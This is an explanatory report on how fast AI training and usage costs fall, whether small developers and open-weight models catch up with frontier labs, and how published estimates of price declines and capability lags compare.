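Chip prices are easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, but it is about 200 times as fast.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) supports a similar rate over a longer period. It finds that the speed of Nvidia's chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled about every 5 years. Dividing the yearly growth in speed by the yearly growth in price gives a 41% yearly gain in performance per dollar.

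On most estimates, better chips reduce training costs less than better algorithms do, but anyone who can buy or rent the chips benefits, regardless of scale. If the compute needed to train a given capability falls 3-fold a year and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, the training cost falls about 4.5-fold a year.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown set out a simple model of what happens next. A developer's investment buys a number of operations, which depends on chip prices, and those operations produce a model of a certain performance, which depends on algorithms. Pilz and colleagues call the combination compute efficiency. When it rises, two things happen at once:

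- The access effect is that a given performance takes less investment, so more people can afford it.
- The performance effect is that a given investment produces higher performance, so everyone who trains models can train better ones.

The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But a company that spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better classifier, if there was still room for improvement.

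In this example, a small developer can spend $1 million on a training run and a large one can spend $100 million. A new capability costs $50 million to train at the start, and efficiency rises 4.5-fold a year. The table converts each budget into what the same training would have cost at the start. In the last column, the large developer also raises its spending 3.5-fold a year, which is how fast Epoch AI estimates the cost of the largest training runs is growing.

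| Years later | Cost of the capability | Small budget is worth | Large budget is worth, if constant | Large budget is worth, if rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | $1 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $11 million | $4.5 million | $450 million | $1.6 billion |
| 2 | $2.5 million | $20 million | $2 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | $0.55 million | $91 million | $9.1 billion | $390 billion |

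The small developer can afford the capability after about two years and seven months, but by then the large developer has moved far ahead. If budgets stay constant, the large developer still has 100 times as much effective compute as the small one after three years. If spending rises, it has about 4,300 times as much, although the small developer's effective compute has also grown 91-fold.

The small developer's wait depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The next table repeats the calculation with other rates of that progress, adding the 49% yearly gain from chips each time.

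| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months until $50 million of training costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | New methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 54 |
| The 2024 estimate | Predicting text | about 3-fold | 31 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 21 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up | 16-fold | 15 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up | almost 60-fold | 10 |

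The catch-up rates suit a follower that can learn from the leader's model. The lower rows are probably too optimistic for a group that has to work alone with its own data. Both kinds of follower also need staff who know how to train models, which the calculation leaves out.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors usually discover new capabilities first and keep an advantage even as those capabilities spread. But they allow that where performance has a ceiling, the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits. Rapidly diminishing returns would have a similar effect. A small lead can still be worth a lot in direct competition, such as algorithmic trading, where the firm with a slightly faster program can take most of the profit.

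### The case for convergence

Three MIT researchers have argued that diminishing returns are strong enough to close the gap even without an obvious ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a leader that increases its spending 3.57-fold every year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). The authors used a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the model size is already the best one for the compute:

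- loss = 1.7 + 1070 × compute^(−0.155)

Only the second term can shrink, and every tenfold increase in effective compute cuts it by 30%. The leader reaches each tenfold increase sooner, but each cut removes less than the one before. So the difference between the two losses grows and then shrinks towards zero, even though the difference in spending keeps growing forever. With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks a little over three years after the two developers were level. With an older formula that has slower returns to compute, it peaks after about ten years.

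If a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations at the start, as the MIT paper assumes, the same formula gives a gap of 0.149 between the losses of the two developers above. After three years in which the large developer raises its spending 3.5-fold annually, the gap falls to 0.105, even though the ratio of their effective compute grows from 100 to 4,300. At the start, the large developer's model gives the correct next token a probability that is typically 16% higher than the small developer's model does. After three years, it is 11% higher.

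Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in real models. The best MMLU-Pro score among models in a fixed price range moved closer to the best score overall. But when they grouped models by parameter count, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They were also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by reinforcement or from synthetic data. A model that learns by trial and error may keep finding new things to do, rather than approach a fixed target as a model that imitates human text does.

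The MIT argument differs from that of Pilz and colleagues more over the returns to spending than over spending itself. Pilz and colleagues hold everyone's investment constant in their basic model of access and performance, and add that rising investment would widen the leaders' advantage. The MIT argument assumes that leaders raise their spending exponentially, but still reaches convergence because it measures the advantage in loss. Extra spending only postpones convergence if returns diminish towards a limit, but it buys a lasting lead if performance keeps growing in a way that people value.

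Both sides assume that small developers get the full benefit of efficiency gains. Evidence that the gains depend on scale, much of it from the same MIT group, makes that doubtful. Convergence would still happen eventually, since any steady improvement brings the small developer closer to the limit, but it could take much longer.

### The same gap can shrink and grow

The MIT group revised its conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which showed that whether small developers catch up depends on how performance is measured. If a score has an upper limit and more compute never lowers it, small and large developers always converge, because both end up near the limit. If a score has no limit, they converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

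Suppose the small developer's effective compute grows as aᵗ and the leader's as bᵗ, where b is larger and t is the number of years. If a score follows the logarithm of compute, the gap between the two developers is t × (ln b − ln a), which widens every year. If it follows the logarithm of that logarithm, the gap is ln(ln b ÷ ln a), which stays constant. If it grows even more slowly with compute, the two developers' scores will converge.

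Many familiar measures come in pairs that fall on opposite sides of this line. Suppose a task consists of many steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. The longest task that a model completes half the time is then:

- number of steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − error rate per step)

If any wrong step fails the task, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete 69-step tasks about half the time, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete 693-step tasks equally often. The models are less than one percentage point apart on a benchmark of single steps, but the second can do tasks ten times as long. As both improve, the difference in accuracy shrinks towards zero while the difference in task length can keep growing. If the loss falls as the Chinchilla formula predicts, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so a leader with a much larger budget can stay several halvings ahead.

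Whether absolute or relative performance matters depends on the job. A stronger chess program helps someone who wants to beat other programs, but not someone who only wants to beat humans, since a cheap phone has long been able to beat the world champion. Fogelson and colleagues expect both patterns in AI, with some abilities spreading widely and others staying with whoever can spend the most. They also point out that a leader may pull further ahead for years before others start to catch up, so a forecast for the next few years can't rely on the long-run result.

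Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score attainable with a given amount of training compute, and found little change over time on four of six tests, the exceptions being mathematics and following instructions. But they compared models from one quarter with models from the next. A 3-fold yearly fall in the compute needed amounts to only 1.3-fold in a quarter, which would be hard to detect in scores that vary so much between models. Small trainers may therefore have gained from better methods on the other four tests too. The finding is easier to reconcile with a yearly fall of 2- or 3-fold than with one of 60-fold.

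### Do efficiency gains reduce spending?

Leading developers have so far used efficiency gains to train more capable models instead of saving money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is the 3.5-fold a year used above, and it estimates that training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute and infrastructure is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These company totals cover more than training, so they don't measure the cost of building a single model.

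After DeepSeek published its cheap and capable models in early 2025, many commentators expected demand for chips to fall. DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. People in the industry replied by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases total consumption. Epoch AI agreed that spending would rise but thought the analogy was weak. Most studies of energy find that efficiency lowers total use, and more fuel-efficient cars mainly save their owners money. The effect on AI spending depends on whether cheaper AI can replace other things people spend money on, above all human labour.

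Efficiency can increase spending on training because each dollar buys more performance, making larger runs more attractive. It can also increase spending on use, because customers find more tasks worth giving to a model. Some improvements encourage larger training runs more than others. Distillation mostly helps followers, so it gives leaders little reason to train larger models. The design changes in DeepSeek-V3 should also work in the largest models, which makes scaling up more worthwhile.

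Epoch AI's main evidence is that algorithms improved rapidly while spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that efficiency always reduces spending, but it does not prove that efficiency caused the growth. Investors may have been responding to the success of ChatGPT, and might have spent heavily even without the efficiency gains.

Large budgets seem to have bought better models, at least until early 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold during the period studied. Compute accounted for 77% of the top model's performance at the beginning and 88% at the end. This pattern matches the prediction that large investors stay ahead by spending more. It does not rule out later convergence, because a leader's scores can keep rising while its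 advantage over smaller developers shrinks.

Spending on ordinary computers shows how the growth in leaders' AI spending could end. In the United States, computer spending rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy once most people owned the machines they needed. If AI stopped at about the level of a good chatbot, better methods would mainly make that chatbot cheaper, leaders would have little reason to keep raising their budgets, and small developers would catch up sooner. If larger models keep taking over more kinds of paid work, the leaders' spending can continue to grow, and small developers will keep gaining capabilities that the leaders have already surpassed.

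## How fast is the price of using a given capability falling?

Most people and companies buy AI as a service, so a capability reaches them once its price falls to what they can afford. Estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of measured capability falls range from 1.7-fold to 13-fold a year, with some much higher. The studies differ mainly in whether they track the cheapest model on sale or the whole market, whether they price tokens or finished tasks, and whether they cover only abilities that were new at the time or include many older ones.

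They also use different units. A 13-fold fall leaves the price at one-thirteenth of its starting level, which is a 92% fall. Economists often give the change in the natural logarithm of the price, and these conversions put everything on one scale:

- yearly fall, as a multiple = e^(yearly fall in logs)
- yearly fall, as a percentage = 1 − 1 ÷ multiple

A fall of 0.51 a year in logs is thus 1.7-fold, or 40%.

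### The cheapest way to reach a score

Epoch AI's latest estimate, in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), is based on the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score at each date, using any model, reasoning setting and token limit. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, Roodman found that this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original price (0.53⁴) remains after a year, a 13-fold fall.

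Scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with the OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold drop is far larger than the drop of about 47-fold that the average rate would have produced. Prices fell fastest on mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and slowest on game-based puzzles, by 7- to 10-fold.

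The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold a year. If the slowdown in between is steady, a task that costs $1,000 when it first becomes possible costs about $27 after one year and $3 after two. At a constant rate of 13-fold a year, it would cost $77 after one year and $6 after two.

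Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The first model to reach a level is also often a large one that its developer built to set records, and a smaller model for ordinary customers may match it within months. Either way, the early rate of price decline is a poor guide to how fast the price falls once a capability has been on the market for years.

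Some estimates are higher still. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls had all happened in the previous year, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, puts the fall over the previous year at about 30-fold, based on Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task.

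### A cheap token can make an expensive answer

Epoch AI's 2025 figures were prices per token, so they miss changes in the number of tokens that models use for each answer.

The cost of using a given capability can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2, set to reason only briefly, reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost roughly three times as much per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to fivefold a year.

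The error can also go the other way when a model with cheap tokens reasons at length. To avoid both errors, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any supplier charged for them at the time. They recovered old prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages, from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted this formula:

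- ln(cost of running the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + b₂ × time

Here b₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. The main results include only efficient models, those for which no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost. The table gives the yearly fall in cost as a multiple.

| Benchmark | Efficient models | 90% interval | All models | Efficient open-weight models |
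|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 | – |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in price as 5- to 10-fold a year. The software result is very weak because it rests on 13 data points and its uncertainty interval includes price increases.

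As in Epoch AI's data, the rate of decline varied with the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year among those in the lowest. The low bands contain abilities that were already old and cheap in 2024, so this fits a pattern in which prices fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

Part of the fall comes from competition and cheaper chips. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues used open models to remove most of the effect of shrinking profit margins, then divided the yearly price decline by the yearly improvement in chips, about 1.4-fold. The remaining yearly decline was about 3.2-fold on GPQA Diamond and 3.3-fold on AIME, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include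 better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts.

For AIME, the 11.7-fold fall in price is roughly the product of three factors: 3.3 from algorithms, 1.4 from chips, and 2.5 from the gap between all models and open ones. For GPQA Diamond, the last factor is only about 1.2. Attributing that factor to competition is a guess, since closed models may instead have improved faster at mathematics. The estimate for algorithms varies less between the two tests, though its intervals are also wide.

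### What the whole market charges

A buyer gets these falls only by switching to the best bargain each time one appears. For the market as a whole, economists use a hedonic index, which estimates how the price of a fixed quality changes when the products themselves keep changing. A simple version for AI models is:

- ln(price per token) = a + b × capability + month effect

Capability is a single number for each model, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. The coefficient b measures how much price rises with capability, and the month effects measure how the price of the same capability changes over time.

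Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data on 358 model versions sold through OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. They held constant a model's capability, its speed, the length of text it accepts, whether it reasons and whether its weights are open. They also gave more weight to heavily used models. They found that the price fell by 71% a year, or 3.4-fold.

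The quality-adjusted price fell because new models offered more for about the same money, and almost none of the fall came from price cuts on existing models. Suppliers changed their list prices in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a version was on sale. Prices of versions already on the market fell by 14% a year when every version was weighted equally. When versions were weighted by use, prices rose by about 11% a year, because Google and DeepSeek had launched two popular models at promotional prices and later raised those prices.

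In early 2025, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of OpenRouter customers' spending on models. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Anthropic never changed the older model's price, so a customer who stayed with it would have saved nothing.

The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell by 17% a year. With quality held constant, it would have fallen by 71%, so customers used most of the potential savings to buy better models. After a year, they paid about 2.9 times as much per token (0.83 ÷ 0.29) as models of the original quality would have cost by then. Most of these customers are app developers who can change models by editing one line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly.

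In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute found a much slower fall. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices from 86 suppliers and estimated capability from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell 1.7-fold a year (0.51 in natural logs), with a 95% interval of 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold.

Again the fall came from new models. The average list price actually rose by 0.07 a year in logs. But the models on sale became more capable, and at the going premium for capability that improvement was worth 0.58 a year:

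- 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51

Half of the total drop came in two months, February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index rose by an estimated 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

A single month of data can change the result substantially. An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a fall of 0.73 a year because it included August 2026, the only month with prices taken from live web pages instead of archived ones. New listings replaced nearly all the old ones in August, but the median price change among the 203 models priced in both months was zero. Zhu concluded that the change of source had caused the August drop and removed August from the data.

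Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell from the data whether it rose or fell. Two of the three versions of the index rose and one fell, and every interval included no change. The main obstacle was that Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume the count was the same in every earlier month. Zhu withdrew the per-task result in the paper's first version. The new data include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so they cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

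### Suspect benchmarks change the rate

Leaked test questions affect price estimates as well as rankings. If a cheap new model scores 75% on a test partly because its training data included some of the questions, a study based on the cheapest model scoring 75% will treat it as having the capability too early and overstate the fall in price. Epoch AI now considers its own 2025 estimate unusually vulnerable to this problem.

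Zhu checked how much contamination matters for a market-wide index. The index uses ten older benchmarks to connect the scores of models from different years. For nine of them, Zhu tested whether models from different years but with equal overall capability did equally well. On six benchmarks they did not. Contamination is one possible reason, but models from different years also differ in what their developers trained them for.

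Zhu then removed those six benchmarks and recalculated everything. The table gives the yearly fall in price as a multiple, with 95% intervals, for three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's estimated capability. A number below 1 means prices rose.

| How the index treats each capability estimate | All ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Draws many possible values (the method Zhu chose in advance) | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.2) |
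| Pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of their time | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.9) | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 2.4 (1.8 to 3.3) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) |

Removing six of the ten benchmarks left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But a price index also depends on how far apart the models are in capability. In the version that treats capability as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable cost 2.7 times as much with all ten benchmarks and 1.6 times as much without the six. New models had improved by about 1.5 standard deviations in either case, but without the six, each standard deviation corresponded to only half as large a difference in log price.

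This result is a reason for caution about any precise figure for quality-adjusted prices, including figures from studies that did not run such a check. It doesn't show that the slower rates are correct, because removing benchmarks also discards useful information, and with Zhu's preferred method the difference between the two columns could be due to chance.

### The estimates on one scale

| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Unit | Yearly fall |
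|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Three years to 2025 | Cheapest model at a score, six benchmarks | Token | 9- to 900-fold (89% to 99.9%) |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | A given level on Artificial Analysis's index | Task | about 30-fold (97%) |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a score, five benchmarks | Question or task | 13-fold (92%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Efficient models at a given score, three benchmarks | Run of the benchmark | 5- to 10-fold (80% to 90%) |
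| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | Whole marketplace, weighted by use | Token | 3.4-fold (71%) |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Whole market, unweighted | Token | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, same models over time | January 2025 to July 2026 | Models already on sale | Token | 1.07-fold (7%) |

An OECD price index, which Zhu cites, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year. This is also at the slow end of the estimates, although the index covers other kinds of AI as well as text models.

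Zhu's data suggest that the whole spread is not fully explained by the cheapest model's price falling faster than the average model's. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold among those above the 75th percentile.

Part of the remaining gap must come from counting tokens instead of tasks. Zhu's index misses savings from models that reach the same answer with less reasoning, which was the only source of savings in the FrontierMath example. The level of ability also matters, because prices fall fastest just after a score is first reached. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond was new in January 2025, whereas half of the models in Zhu's data had already reached the lower of the two thresholds by then. For scores first reached two years earlier, Roodman and Bye's rate of 4.7-fold is not far from the 3.4-fold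 that Zhang and colleagues found across a whole marketplace.

Zhu's index may also have missed the last model in Roodman and Bye's example. That model was released in about July 2026, and new models sometimes appear in Zhu's data a month after launch.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that market-wide prices per token fell at twice the rate Zhu found. Part of the difference is probably that Zhang and colleagues weighted prices by use. In a subset of 56 models from 2025, Zhu found a much steeper fall with this weighting. Zhu's rate also rises to 2.4-fold if capability estimates are treated as exact, and Zhang and colleagues' data include most of 2024, when prices may have been falling faster.

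For someone who wants one well-defined ability and will switch to any model that has it, a price fall of 5- to 13-fold a year seems the most relevant range, faster in the first year and slower after the second. For a typical buyer of tokens, a fall of about threefold a year is more realistic. Someone who keeps using the same model should expect almost no fall.

### Do low prices reflect low costs?

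A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering part of the cost of using AI. AI companies have made large losses, so prices may have fallen partly because the companies charge less than their costs. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) similarly argues that the cheapest models are priced below the cost of serving them and that private credit covers the difference.

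A constant subsidy would make prices lower but wouldn't make them keep falling, so subsidies can explain the trend only if they have grown. Suppose suppliers went from charging twice their costs to charging half their costs over two years. Prices would fall fourfold with no technical progress. At 13-fold a year, prices fall 169-fold in two years, and dividing by four leaves a 42-fold fall in costs, or 6.5-fold a year, so costs would still be falling rapidly even with a subsidy change this large. The same change would matter much more for the market-wide estimates, because it would halve prices each year, which is a faster fall than the whole decline in Zhu's index.

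Open-weight models offer a partial check on whether falling prices reflect falling costs, because many companies compete to run them and few could sell below cost for long. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of a given score on these models fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year. Some physical evidence does not depend on prices. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work.

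Subsidies still matter for users because a supplier can withdraw them, as happened on a small scale when two promotional prices on OpenRouter went up. Most studies use list prices, but large customers often get discounts. If those discounts have been growing, the prices companies pay have fallen faster than the published estimates.

### Retries and human checking

Another reader pointed out that a benchmark score leaves out much of the cost of getting work done. A company may have to run a model several times, build software around it and pay someone to approve the result. If attempts succeed or fail independently and someone checks each one, then:

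- cost per successful task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $1, paying a person to check the result costs $5, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs $12. If the model becomes 13 times cheaper and nothing else changes, the cost per success falls only 15%, to about $10.15. If a program can check the result for almost nothing, as with some coding and mathematics, the same price cut lowers the cost per success from $2 to about 15 cents.

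Human labour slows the trend, because it doesn't get cheaper when the model does. Retries alone don't slow it, because models with the same score need about the same number of attempts. The 13-fold rate therefore applies most directly to tasks that software can check, or to users who don't much care about mistakes. For other work, a better model may save more money than a cheaper one, by raising the success rate or making it safe to check less often.

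### The best performance keeps getting dearer

The price of a fixed capability can fall while the price of the best available performance rises. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark grew 3- to 18-fold a year. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs ten times as much as the last one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

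Higher spending accounts for some of the apparent progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast on a logistic scale. Improvement on the mathematics and software benchmarks slowed less, by roughly 15% to 20%, possibly because reinforcement learning helped on those two tests without always making the models more expensive to run. These estimates are rough, and the trend in record costs depends on only a handful of models for each benchmark.

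In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the cost of using models will be a growing burden on AI progress. Reinforcement learning (RL) has improved models partly by making each step of their reasoning better, but mostly by letting them make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in the first reasoning models. A company can spread the one-off cost of training over all its customers, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

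Ord also argued that developers cannot easily avoid this by doing more training. In OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning model, o1, 100 times more computation during use raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

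Early increases in computation for this stage were affordable because it had used only about 1% as much as the rest of training. By late 2025 it was approaching the same amount as the rest, so each further tenfold increase would multiply the total cost of training several times. Longer reasoning would then be the main way to get better results from more computation.

Ord's second essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), uses tests from METR, a research group that measures the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete by the time a human expert would need. Ord divided the cost of each agent's work by that time to get an hourly rate. A human engineer costs about $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour and xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents. Near the limit of their abilities, they cost $350 and $13 an hour, respectively.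 GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

Agents that could do longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, in which case practical use would fall further and further behind METR's headline results. But the sample was small, and METR's costs for the OpenAI models were estimates based on the prices of the older, expensive o1. The method may also exaggerate the rates near the limit, because it divides the whole budget an agent was allowed by the length of task it completes half the time, and some of that budget may have gone towards occasional successes on longer tasks.

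Epoch AI replied that the burden is real but temporary. Ord's second essay compared models that were the best available when they came out, so it shows only the initial cost of a new capability. Epoch AI estimated that this cost then falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold a year, software that an AI could first build for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Costs fall because smaller models learn to match larger ones, suppliers find cheaper ways to run them, chips improve, and developers train models to reason more concisely.

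The reply also questioned the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, there were few data points, and better reinforcement learning methods can give much steeper gains. In one comparison, at far smaller scales than o1, a newer method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one. However, Epoch AI accepted that prices may not keep falling so quickly. Models below a certain size probably cannot be good general agents, however well they are distilled. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do especially well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in price may not carry over to real work.

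The two positions are compatible, since Ord also expected new abilities to become cheaper after a wait. Whether and how fast that wait is growing depends on how quickly the starting price of new capabilities rises and how quickly each one then gets cheaper. Suppose a capability becomes widely affordable once its price falls to a fixed level. If starting prices rise 3-fold a year and each capability then gets 10 times cheaper annually, two capabilities that appear a year apart become affordable about a year and a half apart. With an 18-fold rise and a 5-fold fall, they become affordable 2.8 years apart. Cheap models would keep improving in both cases, but they would fall further behind the frontier each year.

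However, a fixed price is a strict test for tasks that keep getting longer. An agent that does a week's work can cost far more than one that does an hour's work and still be a bargain, so the wait may grow more slowly for companies that compare the agent's price with a salary.

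## How long do open and locally run models take to catch up?

Low prices help people who buy AI as a service, but anyone who wants to run a model privately, where no supplier can monitor or refuse requests, has to wait until a company publishes the weights of a good enough one. That wait is the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a given level and a cheaper or more open class of model reaching it. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the frontier. Models that fit on a home computer are further behind.

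### Models for one graphics card

Measuring a lag takes three steps:

1. Choose a score on a test.
2. Find the first frontier model and the first open model to reach it.
3. Count the days between their releases.

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag for models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. They were 7 months behind the frontier on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, 6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, and 12 months behind on LMArena, a site where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

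For example, the first frontier model in the data to score at least 80% on MMLU-Pro was OpenAI's o1, released on December 5, 2024. The first model for a single card to do so was EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, released on July 15, 2025. The lag was therefore 222 days, or a little over seven months. Other thresholds give different answers:

| MMLU-Pro score | First frontier model | First single-card model | Lag |
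|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B, January 2025 | 254 days |
| 77% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Qwen3 models, April 2025 | 189 days |
| 79% | o1, December 2024 | Qwen3 32B, April 2025 | 145 days |
| 80% | o1, December 2024 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | 222 days |
| 84% | o1, December 2024 | None by early August 2025 | Over 240 days |

Qwen3 32B scored 79.8%, so moving the threshold from 80% to 79% shortens the lag by 77 days. A lag based on a single threshold is therefore not very reliable. The wait in the last row was still unfinished in August 2025, and an average that leaves out unfinished waits will be too short.

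The 12-month lag on LMArena fits Epoch AI's warning that developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks, which is harder when voters bring their own questions. The single-card figures may also slightly understate the lag. At 16 bits per parameter, EXAONE 4.0 32B takes up 64 gigabytes, twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so anyone using that card has to run a quantized version, which may be weaker than the one tested.

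### The best open models of any size

The lag is shorter for open models that don't have to fit on one graphics card. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the frontier. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

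In its four-month estimate, Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It still counts as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro because their uncertainty intervals overlap widely. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would be six months.

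The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports similar figures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates a lag of four to seven months based on AISI's own hacking tests, down from six to ten for most of 2025. A later AISI update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concludes that this gap has broadly held.

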